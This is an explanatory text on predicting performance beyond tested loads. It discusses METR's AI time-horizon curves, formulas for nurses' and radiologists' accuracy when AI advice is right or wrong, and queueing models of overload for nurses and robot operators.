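### Averaging the curves or reporting the range

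One remedy is *model averaging*, in which the analyst gives each curve a weight and takes the weighted average of their predictions. With equal weights, the prediction for fourteen patients is 65.5 per cent. To get an interval, the analyst can simulate many results from each curve, in proportion to its weight, and pool them. The pooled interval then reflects the disagreement between the curves.

Analysts often set the weights by how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. That works if the curves differ inside the tested range. Here they barely differ, so the weights would come almost entirely from the analyst's judgement about how wards behave. Someone who thinks a breakpoint is unlikely might give that curve a weight of 0.1, while someone who has worked through a bad flu season might give it 0.7.

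The average can also be a poor prediction. Averaging only the straight line and the line with a breakpoint gives about 64 per cent, 16 points away from both. If one of those two curves is right, the ward will either cope fairly well or fail badly, and a plan based on 64 per cent won't suit either outcome.

For a case like this it's better to report the range, from 47.5 to 80 per cent, and say which curve gives each end. The range covers only the curves that somebody tried, and it isn't a 95 per cent interval. Its lower end also depends on a guess about where the breakpoint comes. Moving the breakpoint to eight patients lowers the prediction for fourteen to 41 per cent, and moving it to twelve raises the prediction to 67.

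Even a wide range of predictions can support a decision if every curve falls on the same side of the required minimum. If the minimum is 75 per cent, every curve meets it at ten patients per nurse. At eleven, only the line with a breakpoint falls below it, so eleven is a useful load to test next, preferably in a simulator. About 250 deteriorating patients at that load would give a margin of error of five points, enough to tell 71.5 per cent from 84.5. Separating the straight line from the logistic curve would take far more patients, since the two differ by only about three and a half points there. Testing harder cases that were not used to fit the curves is also the most direct check on any extrapolation.

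### METR's curve of AI success against task length

Tests of AI working alone provide far more data but raise the same problems. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For each AI system, METR fits a logistic curve of success against task length, as described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The system's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

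With t for the length of a task, h for the time horizon and β for the steepness, the formula amounts to:

P = 100 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR's formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. The choice of scale again affects the prediction. When fitted to the ward trial, with patients per nurse in place of hours, the formula predicts 80 per cent at fourteen patients, whereas the ordinary logistic curve predicted 69. It also comes within about 0.1 points of all three tested results.

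Task length explains only part of why an AI fails. METR's example is GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The smooth curve is an average over a set of tasks, so how it extends to longer tasks depends on which ones people build.

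In March 2026, METR checked how much its results depended on the choice of curve by trying eleven alternatives on the same data (METR, 2026). These included logistic curves with a common slope for all systems, curves with thicker tails, and a simple rolling average. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the system with the longest horizon, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The choice generally mattered less for weaker systems, whose horizons lay well inside the range of task lengths tested.

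Results on the easiest tasks also affected the estimates at the hard end. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and fitting those failures made the logistic curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The ward's straight line behaves the same way. If nurses had caught 93 per cent of deteriorating patients at four per nurse instead of 95, the line would be flatter and the prediction for fourteen would rise from 80 per cent to about 83. A software fault on a few quiet shifts could therefore raise the ward's predicted performance in a surge.

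To see which curves predict best, METR repeatedly left out a family of similar tasks, refitted each curve and predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with a common slope did best, and several others were close behind. But the omitted families covered the same task lengths as the rest, so this is good evidence for choosing a curve within the suite and weak evidence about longer tasks. The suite had no tasks of more than 30 hours, and METR notes that almost nothing constrains the curve for the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Extrapolating from these, the formula gives a success rate of about 30 per cent on 48-hour tasks.

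METR's published intervals show how quickly uncertainty grows near the edge of the tested range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon and attributes its width to the small number of very long tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or more lowered the upper limit for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

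Those intervals omit some sources of error, including errors in the scale of challenge. METR treats task lengths as known, but the lengths of some long tasks are estimates because nobody has a reliable human time for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. To address the same problem, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that trend back to zero noise. The result suggested that removing the noise could lower the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent, but this correction is also an extrapolation, and METR warns against relying on the numbers.

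The curve may also have the wrong shape inside the tested range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) modeled the relationship between human time and difficulty with a flexible curve called a spline. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The spline model scored better than the standard one on all twelve of their measures of prediction for tasks left out of the fit.

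Nguyen and Fithian could find the flat stretch only because METR had plenty of tasks on both sides of it. They see no prior reason for longer tasks to follow the straight line, and they note that the curve might flatten or steepen again beyond the present suite. Their data also show that treating repeated attempts as independent can be misleading. If attempts were independent, an AI would get the same result on every attempt at about 60 per cent of tasks, but the actual figure was 83 per cent. Repeated tests on the same case, whether of an AI or a nurse, therefore add less information than the same number of independent tests would.

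A related problem affects forecasts of how time horizons will grow from one generation of AI to the next. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable growth models that matched the existing results equally well but gave very different forecasts. He plotted growth against calendar date, so this isn't evidence about longer tasks, but the ward has the same problem because its curves also match wherever there are data.

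In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. This limit is well below the length of the longest tasks because the suite has few tasks near that end of the range. A nursing study with ten cases has much less data than METR has from some 230 tasks, and its participants may also change how they work under pressure. Extending its curve as far would require strong evidence from other sources.

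METR next tested harder tasks. Its November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of them useful. Longer software tasks extend the old scale, but tasks that depend on judgement may be hard for reasons that their length in hours doesn't capture.

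## Predicting joint performance from how people respond to right and wrong AI advice

A performance curve treats the nurse and the AI's score as a single unit. To estimate how the two will do past the tested range, testers can instead split the trial's results by whether the score was right. They measure how often the nurse decides correctly when the score is right and when it is wrong, then reweight the two rates for conditions in which the score is wrong more often. Late laboratory results or an unfamiliar strain of flu could easily produce such conditions. The trial will have included some wrong scores, so the hospital has at least seen how its nurses respond to them.

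### The recombination formula

Let *a* be the share of patients for whom the AI is right, *R* the nurse's accuracy when its advice is right, and *W* her accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

Joint accuracy = a × R + (1 − a) × W

Suppose R is 95 per cent and W is 40 per cent (the ward figures are again invented). If the AI is right about 90 of every 100 patients, the nurse is right about 85.5 of those 90 and 4 of the other 10, or 89.5 per cent overall. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60 per cent and R and W stay the same, the nurse is right about 57 of the 60 and 16 of the other 40, or 73 per cent overall.

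Because R and W are 55 points apart, the pair's accuracy falls 5.5 points for every ten points the AI's accuracy falls. If nurses working alone are right 80 per cent of the time, the score stops helping once its accuracy drops to about 73 per cent. Below that, the hospital would do better to switch it off, provided that the nurses could still reach 80 per cent alone in the conditions that made the score fail.

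The formula's advantage over a fitted curve is that there is no shape to choose, because a weighted average of two fixed rates is always a straight line. But people's rates may not stay fixed. Nurses who notice that the score keeps failing might grow warier and reject more good advice (R falls to 90 per cent) as well as more bad advice (W rises to 60 per cent).

| AI accuracy | Nurses rely on it as in the trial | Warier nurses |
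|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 87% |
| 80% | 84% | 84% |
| 60% | 73% | 78% |
| 40% | 62% | 72% |

Wariness lowers joint accuracy a little while the AI is good and raises it a lot when the AI is bad. But people could also end up correcting fewer of the AI's errors. A nurse with fourteen patients, for example, may have no time to check a score she doubts. If W drops to 20 per cent, joint accuracy is only 65 per cent when the AI is 60 per cent accurate. The formula therefore replaces a guess about the shape of a curve with a guess about how people will behave. Testers can at least investigate that behaviour by making the AI fail more often in a simulator and tracking how people's performance falls and recovers.

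### Measuring the two rates

A hospital can't work out R and W from the overall share of recommendations that nurses follow. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time, with users who follow two-thirds of its advice. The users get everything right if they reject only wrong advice, but are right only a third of the time if they reject only right advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting right advice *under-reliance* (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026), and the overall share doesn't separate the two.

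W depends on both the nurse's skill and her reliance on the AI. To separate them, testers can ask for her answer before and after she sees the score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible outcomes when her first answer and the advice disagree: she keeps or abandons a right answer, or she keeps or abandons a wrong one. When the two agree, testers can't tell whether she relied on the AI.

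For a yes-or-no decision, W is the share of the AI's errors that the nurse would have avoided alone, multiplied by the share of those on which she sticks to her own answer. If she would have avoided 60 per cent of the AI's errors alone and sticks to her answer on two-thirds of those, W is 40 per cent. If overload reduces the first share to 45 per cent, W falls to 30 per cent, even though she is as sceptical of the score as before.

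Asking for a first answer has a drawback, because a nurse who has written down her view may be more inclined to defend it than she would be on a shift. The alternative is to compare people who have the AI with people who don't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) works out how often people accept right and wrong advice, using one method or the other depending on how each dataset was collected.

W is also hard to measure when the AI is accurate. In a trial with 400 patients and an AI that gives correct advice for 90 per cent of them, the advice is wrong for only 40 patients. The margin of error is about 2 points for R and 15 for W. At 60 per cent AI accuracy, the predicted 73 per cent has a margin of about 6 points, nearly all of it from W. Testers can add more wrong advice to the trial, but if they add too much, the participants may notice and behave differently.

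### From trial to clinic in breast screening

The best worked-out use of this arithmetic is *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003), a study of a tool that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. A specialist, called a reader, looks at the X-rays and the marks and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers wanted to predict results in ordinary clinics from a controlled trial. Fewer than 1 per cent of screened women have cancer, so trials include a far higher proportion of women with cancer, and their mix of obvious and faint cancers may also differ from the mix in clinics.

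They considered only women with cancer, so the tool is wrong when it leaves the cancer unmarked and the reader is wrong when she does not recall the patient. They divided the cancers into classes and applied the formula to each:

Joint accuracy = the sum over all classes of p × [a × R + (1 − a) × W]

Here p is the share of cases in a class, and a, R and W are the rates within that class. Their example has two classes and uses illustrative numbers, whose orders of magnitude they consider realistic.

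| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Tool marks the cancer (a) | 93% | 59% |
| Reader recalls a marked cancer (R) | 86% | 60% |
| Reader recalls an unmarked cancer (W) | 82% | 10% |
| Joint accuracy | 85.7% | 39.5% |

Weighting the two classes by their shares gives a joint accuracy of 76.5 per cent in the trial and 81.1 per cent in the clinic, where the cancers are easier.

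A ward in a crisis faces the opposite change. Suppose half the cancers were difficult. The class-by-class formula gives 63 per cent. An analyst who ignored the classes would use the trial's overall rates, about 82 per cent for R and 39 per cent for W, and predict 72 per cent. This is nine points too high, even though no reader has changed how she treats the tool. The overall R comes mostly from easy cancers and falls as difficult ones replace them, so a change in the mix of cases can look like a change in reliance.

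The classes also show that a failing tool would do the most damage on difficult cancers. If it stopped marking anything and readers reacted to each unmarked cancer as before, their miss rate would rise by about 4 percentage points on easy cancers and 30 on difficult ones. Improvements to the tool would also help most on difficult cancers. Strigini and colleagues calculate that cutting the tool's misses on easy cancers to a tenth would reduce the clinic's miss rate only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent, while the same cut on difficult cancers would reduce it to 17.1.

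They warn that the formula is a good guide only to small changes, because readers may grow complacent about a better tool or learn to catch the failures of a worse one. They add that cancers are so rare in screening that readers may not see enough of the tool's misses to notice a change in the miss rate. If so, reliance would stay stable and the formula would be more accurate, but patients would be worse off if the tool deteriorated, because readers would not learn to catch its additional misses.

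### What happened when the tool missed more cancers

The same group then set out to measure W. The British trial they were using included only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed, which was too few. So for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the tool's marks. Afterwards, 19 other readers judged the same X-rays without the marks.

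| Tool's output for the cancer | Recalled by readers with the tool | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all | 21% | 46% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Readers apparently took a lack of marks as reassurance, though the tool's makers had designed it only to draw attention to suspicious areas.

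The experimenters had hidden the tool's decline. It had missed about 30 per cent of the cancers in the earlier trial and now missed 67 per cent. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the usual proportion. This is some evidence that people can keep relying on a tool whose accuracy has halved, at least for one session.

The comparison has weaknesses because readers were not randomly assigned to use the tool and six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those six raises the figures for unmarked cancers to 33 and 54 per cent, which is still a large gap.

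These results also allow a rough check of the recombination formula. Across the 20 missed cancers, W is about 39 per cent. With R at 81 per cent and a tool that marks 73 per cent of cancers correctly, as in the original trial, the formula predicts that readers would recall about 70 per cent. They recalled 76 per cent. The six-point error is fairly small, and is most likely due to the later set containing harder cancers. But this check uses results from harder conditions to predict performance in easier ones, and a hospital preparing for a surge needs to do the reverse.

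### When the same cases are hard for both

Without a joint trial, a hospital can multiply the reader's and the tool's separate miss rates to estimate how many cancers both would miss, but only if their errors are independent. This means that the reader is equally likely to miss a cancer whether or not the tool missed it. If readers alone miss 25 per cent of cancers and the tool misses 32 per cent, independence would mean that both miss 8 per cent.

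Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, showed how badly this can fail. They reanalysed the original trial, in which 50 readers judged 60 cancers both with and without the tool. They called a cancer difficult if at least half the readers missed it without the tool.

| | 45 easy cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
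| Most readers, without the tool | 90% recalled | 29% recalled |
| Tool alone | 82% marked | 27% marked |

Multiplying the miss rates within each group and then averaging gives an estimate that the reader and the tool both miss about 14 per cent of cancers, instead of 8 per cent. The true figure could be higher still, because some cancers within each group are fainter than others. The readers' drop from 90 to 29 per cent is partly built in, because their own misses defined the groups. The tool's drop isn't built in this way, but its 27 per cent comes from only 15 difficult cancers and could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 55 per cent.

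Because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too, a human check is weakest where the AI is most likely to err. This also makes the break-even point of 73 per cent calculated for the ward unreliable, since W can change with the cause of the AI's errors. If a software fault lowers the score's accuracy, the new errors will include ordinary patients whom a nurse can judge well by herself, so W may be higher than in the trial. If the score fails because patients have become harder to assess, W will probably be lower, and the nurses' unaided accuracy will also fall from 80 per cent. A hospital needs to know why its AI would err more often before it can use the formula to predict joint performance.

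The tool's effect varied by reader as well as by case. With the tool, the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from normal X-rays recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, while the six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones. The original trial had reported no significant effect on average, and Povyakalo and colleagues argue that these gains and losses cancelled out. They chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and one group had only six readers, so the finding needs a fresh test. If it holds, the formula also needs separate rates for different kinds of reader, and its prediction would change with the mix of staff.

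### A simulation of nurses' reliance

The recombination formula has no rule for how reliance shifts as an AI gets worse. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, proposes one. Leaving out small random terms, the model is:

Reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

Error = Reliance × (1 − A)

A is the AI's accuracy from 0 to 1, E is the nurse's experience in years divided by ten, and C is the task's complexity (0, 0.5 or 1). For a novice on a highly complex task, reliance is 0.94 and the error rate is 9.4 per cent if the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. If the AI is right only half the time, reliance is still 0.82 and the error rate is 41 per cent.

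Tajima then works backwards to the lowest AI accuracy that would keep errors under a chosen limit.

| | Errors under 10% | Errors under 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, highly complex task | 89.4% | 77.9% |
| Ten years' experience, simple task | 80.6% | 53.9% |

These thresholds are less well supported than they appear, because the 270,000 simulated decisions add no evidence about real ones. The human data are nine averages from three randomised experiments with 3,502 online workers, none recruited as nurses, who used an AI to guess whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. These averages determine only the first two numbers in the reliance equation. Tajima chose the other four on theoretical grounds, so the gap between novices and experienced nurses is assumed, not measured.

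Even the slope for AI accuracy is doubtful. Fitted separately, the three experiments give slopes of 0.023, 0.037 and 0.158, all lower than the combined slope of 0.201. An average of the three couldn't be higher than all of them, so the combined slope must partly reflect differences between the experiments. The experiment with the least accurate AI also had the lowest overall agreement, which would make the combined slope steeper.

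The thresholds hardly move when the slope changes. Resampling the three experiments gives a range of 87.7 to 89.8 per cent for the 89.4 per cent threshold. The thresholds are stable mostly because the model's novice usually agrees with the AI. A nurse who copied every recommendation would make exactly the AI's errors, so she would need an AI with 90 per cent accuracy to keep her error rate at 10 per cent. The novice agrees with about 94 per cent of recommendations, so the accuracy needed is nearly the same.

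In terms of the recombination formula, the error equation sets R to 100 per cent and assumes that a nurse who overrides the AI is always right. Tajima relaxes this in a further analysis, where p is the clinician's own accuracy:

Error = Reliance × (1 − A) + (1 − Reliance) × (1 − p)

The novice's thresholds barely change, because she seldom overrides. The experienced nurse overrides often and makes her own mistakes, so on a simple task no AI is accurate enough to keep errors under 10 per cent if p is 70 per cent or less. In another variant, clinicians catch more of the wrong recommendations. With the correction factor set to one half, the novice's threshold for 20 per cent errors falls from 77.9 to 51.6 per cent.

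So the answer depends heavily on how well nurses spot wrong advice, which overall agreement rates don't measure. The model also leaves out time pressure, the main challenge in a surge. Tajima describes the thresholds as illustrative, asks for tests with nurses, and warns against applying the reliance equation outside the simulated accuracy range of 50 to 90 per cent.

### Ability alone and ability with AI

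R and W are averages over people. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, propose a model that gives each person two abilities:

Chance of a right answer alone = f(θ − β)

Chance of a right answer with AI = f(κ − β − γ)

The function f is the logistic curve. θ is the person's ability when working alone, and κ is their ability with AI. β is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when an AI is available. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, the chance of a right answer is 73 per cent.

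They fitted the model to 11,008 answers from 667 people. Each person answered multiple-choice questions in one subject (mathematics, physics or moral reasoning), first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both now long out of date. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent and Llama alone got 39 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16.

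The two abilities were only moderately correlated (0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone), so a hospital can't assume its best nurses will also be the best at using the score. The model with two abilities also predicted left-out answers better than a model with one ability, though only inside the tested range.

People improved even on questions that the researchers classed as ones the AI could not solve alone, which would mean that W was higher than people's unaided accuracy. But this group included any question that the AI got right in no more than half of its separate attempts, so the AI may well have given the right answer in some conversations.

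Riedl and Weidmann's figures also allow a test of recombination across two AIs. The outcome is harm, meaning that a person would be right alone but wrong with the AI. For people who used GPT-4o, the estimated chance of harm was 10 per cent when the AI was wrong and about 8 per cent when it was right, or 8.6 per cent overall. GPT-4o was wrong on 31 per cent of questions and Llama on 58 per cent. If people who used Llama had been harmed at the GPT-4o rates, harm would have occurred on about 9 per cent of questions, but the estimate was 12.3 per cent. Riedl and Weidmann attribute Llama's greater harm almost entirely to its higher error rate. By this calculation, the error rate explains less than a fifth of the difference between the two AIs, and the rest comes from different chances of harm when the AI is right or wrong. A hospital that replaces its score should therefore measure R and W again.

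A second dataset in the study is closer to the situation of a nurse reading a risk score, who can't ask it questions. It comes from an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, with 1,621 people and 65,840 answers. Participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, or answered logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some worked alone. The rest saw an AI's answer, its confidence and in some cases an explanation, but couldn't reply to the AI.

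| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Together | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change from working alone, AI right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change from working alone, AI wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |

On average, people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone on every task. But the AI was wrong on 23 items, and people with the AI did worse than people alone on every one. The recombination formula predicts that the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI's accuracy were about 63 per cent for book reviews, 54 for beer reviews and 37 for logical reasoning. Nobody tested the AI at those levels, and the predictions hold only if people respond to its new mistakes as they did to the old ones.

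Participants also differed widely in how readily they deferred to the AI, and on beer reviews and logical reasoning they varied nearly as much in deference as in judgment. Someone who defers a lot will score well while the AI is mostly right but lose the most when it starts to fail, so the people who perform best in an ordinary trial could be among the worst performers in a crisis.

Riedl and Weidmann also tested whether the advantage of working together would hold with different questions, by treating the test items as a sample from all similar items. For both kinds of review, people with the AI still did better than either people alone or the AI alone. For logical reasoning, the estimated advantage was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so it did not generalise beyond the 20 questions in the test. The same concern applies to the nursing study, which used ten cases. The losses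 on items that the AI got wrong did generalise on all three tasks.

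## Predicting overload when demands exceed human attention

The recombination formula doesn't account for time. Even a nurse who would catch most of the AI's mistakes if she looked at them will catch none while she is busy with another patient. How often she is busy depends on how fast requests for her attention arrive and how fast she deals with them. A hospital can measure both on an ordinary shift.

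### A queue for one nurse

The *arrival rate* is the number of requests that reach the nurse per hour. The *service rate* is the number she could handle per hour if she never had to wait for one. *Utilisation* is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, which is also the share of her time she is busy.

Suppose each request takes five minutes on average, so that her service rate is 12 an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and she takes them in order. The time each one needs also varies at random, with many short requests and a few long ones. The average time from a request's arrival until she has finished with it is then:

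Mean time to resolution, in minutes = 60 / (service rate − arrival rate)

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to resolution | Resolved within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 7 minutes | 99% |
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 95% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 78% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 39% |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

An analyst who tested the nurse at 6 and 9 requests an hour and drew a straight line through the two delays would predict a delay of about 27 minutes at 11, less than half the correct figure. The nurse in this model never tires and works equally well at every load. She falls behind at higher loads because she has less idle time to catch up after a cluster of requests. Her idle time drops from fifteen minutes an hour at 9 requests to five at 11, so the next cluster often arrives before she has cleared the last.

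Utilisation rises in a straight line with the request rate, although delays do not. It is 50 per cent at 6 requests an hour and 75 per cent at 9, so it will reach 100 per cent at 12. Testers who record how busy the nurse is, as well as how long patients wait, can therefore estimate where the collapse will come without testing near it. An analyst needs this kind of outside evidence to place a breakpoint on a performance curve.

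The predicted delays are less reliable than the predicted limit. If every request took exactly five minutes, the mean time to resolution at 11 requests an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60, but the limit would still be 12. The 60 minutes is also a long-run average. If the nurse starts her shift with no backlog, a request that arrives an hour later will take about 20 minutes on average, and one that arrives after twelve hours will take only about 45. A one-hour simulator session would therefore make 11 requests an hour look much safer than it is.

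The same arithmetic applies to alarms. In AAMI's hospital data, each patient's monitors produced about four alarms an hour on average. If a nurse needs two minutes on average to check an alarm, the mean time from alarm to resolution is about 4 minutes with four patients, 6 with five, 10 with six and 28 with seven. With eight patients, alarms arrive faster than the nurse can check them. A trial that stopped at six patients would have found a modest slowdown and missed the overload at eight.

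Real nurses avoid this queue by not checking every alarm, which also makes a ward look less loaded than it is. *Reducing alarm fatigue* (Hussain, Dewey and Weibel, 2017) reports that about 80 per cent of alarms from intensive-care monitors are irrelevant. It describes a patient in 2010 who kept pulling off a finger sensor until staff stopped paying attention to the alarms. When the patient's breathing and blood oxygen did worsen, alarms sounded for an hour before anyone came, and the patient suffered severe brain damage.

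Hussain and colleagues propose that monitors rank alarms by how ill the patient is. Suppose one alarm in five is urgent, the monitor always identifies the urgent ones correctly, and the nurse interrupts any other work to handle them. With eight patients, she would still resolve urgent alarms in about two and a half minutes, while the backlog of other alarms grew without limit. Ranking can therefore protect the most important task well past the point of overload. It also makes ranking errors more harmful, because a sick patient whom the monitor ranks as stable would wait in a backlog that the nurse never clears.

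### How many robots one person can supervise

Robotics researchers study how many robots a single operator can look after, a number called *fan-out*. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it going again.

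Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot runs for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, the fan-out is 12. Twelve such robots would take up all of the operator's time, so this fan-out is the same as a utilisation of 100 per cent. The operator could keep up only if no two robots needed help at the same time.

When robots get stuck at random, some have to wait for help. A waiting robot makes no new requests, so the queue can't grow without limit as the nurse's can. Instead, more and more of the fleet stands idle. The next table applies the standard queueing model for a fixed number of machines to these robots.

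| Robots in the fleet | Robots working, on average | Mean time out of action per stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.2 | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 9.3 | 16 minutes |
| 18 | 10.8 | 36 minutes |
| 24 | 11.0 | 65 minutes |

The middle column levels off at 11, which resembles the plateau that Olsen and Goodrich suggest looking for when measuring fan-out, by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. If the job is to search a field, the only harm in going from 12 robots to 24 is wasted money. If the robots are cars that stop at junctions, the last column, which has no plateau, matters more.

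Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots of different abilities that shared one interface, so the formula should have given the same effort per interaction for every type of robot. They report that the formula describes many features of the work but that the real relationships are more complicated.

Two of the complications affect extrapolation. When the researchers measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and waiting for it to stall, their estimates were consistently too long. Real users redirected robots before they stalled, and gave them shorter goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. Interaction time probably grows with the fleet, because the operator has to monitor more robots, choose which to help and recall what each was doing. A formula that uses times measured with two robots will therefore overestimate how well an operator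 can manage twelve. Olsen and Wood preferred to give users far more robots than they could manage and count how many were active, which tests the operator under overload instead of predicting overload performance from light loads.

The biggest delay may come before the operator knows there is a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

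Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example above, five minutes of waiting per stop would lower the fan-out from 12 to 6.5. Waiting time is the time a vehicle spends in a queue plus the time that passes because the operator hasn't noticed it needs help.

Cummings and Mitchell measured delays as 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The average delay was 82 seconds while the operator dealt with a drone, 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the lighter session and 72 per cent in the heavier one. A queueing model assumes that the operator always knows which drones are waiting, so it would have left out most of the delay.

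Including the waiting times lowered predicted capacity in the heavier session by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on which of four decision aids people had. One aid, meant to prevent overload, highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

Only three people used each aid, though, and everybody had four drones. The experiment shows where the time went with four, but it didn't test the predicted maximum by giving operators more. Cummings and Mitchell present their figure only as an upper limit, and they cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Keeping the nurse with five-minute requests below that level would mean planning for about 8 an hour instead of 12.

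Both formulas assume that vehicles are identical and their problems unrelated. Fleets are often mixed, however. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes an MIT simulation in which one person supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. Assuming that problems are unrelated is more dangerous, as events in San Francisco showed.

### How people hide approaching overload

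Queueing models also assume that people work at a steady pace, but people under pressure don't. In his 1997 account of *compensatory control*, the psychologist Robert Hockey described how people under strain make more effort to protect the task they consider most important. As a result, they neglect secondary tasks, switch to simpler strategies that need less thought, feel more strained, and are tired afterwards. They may also decide to accept a lower standard.

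On the flu ward, the nurse might put off her charting and stop talking to families. She might spend four minutes on a request instead of five, and look at the score without looking at the patient. The hospital is plotting only the share of deteriorating patients she catches, which could stay level throughout.

Working faster can make performance appear to improve as load rises. At 9 requests an hour and five minutes each, the mean time to resolution is 20 minutes. If the load rises to 11 and she cuts her average to four minutes, the mean falls to 15. She also seems to have time to spare, because her utilisation is 73 per cent, compared with 92 per cent at her old pace. But speeding up has only raised the limit from 12 requests an hour to 15. At 14, the mean is back to 60 minutes, and she has already used the easiest way to cope.

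The time an operator spends on each request is one of the best early signs of overload. If it shrinks as the load rises, she has begun to use her reserve capacity. Testers should calculate utilisation from her times at an ordinary load.

A secondary task is another way to measure spare attention. Olsen and Goodrich suggest having operators do mental arithmetic, read email or hold a made-up phone conversation while they supervise a robot. If they get less of the secondary task done, the robot is taking more of their attention, even if it reaches its target just as quickly. Nurses shouldn't be given arithmetic problems while caring for real patients, but a hospital could track how late they finish ordinary work that can be postponed, such as charting.

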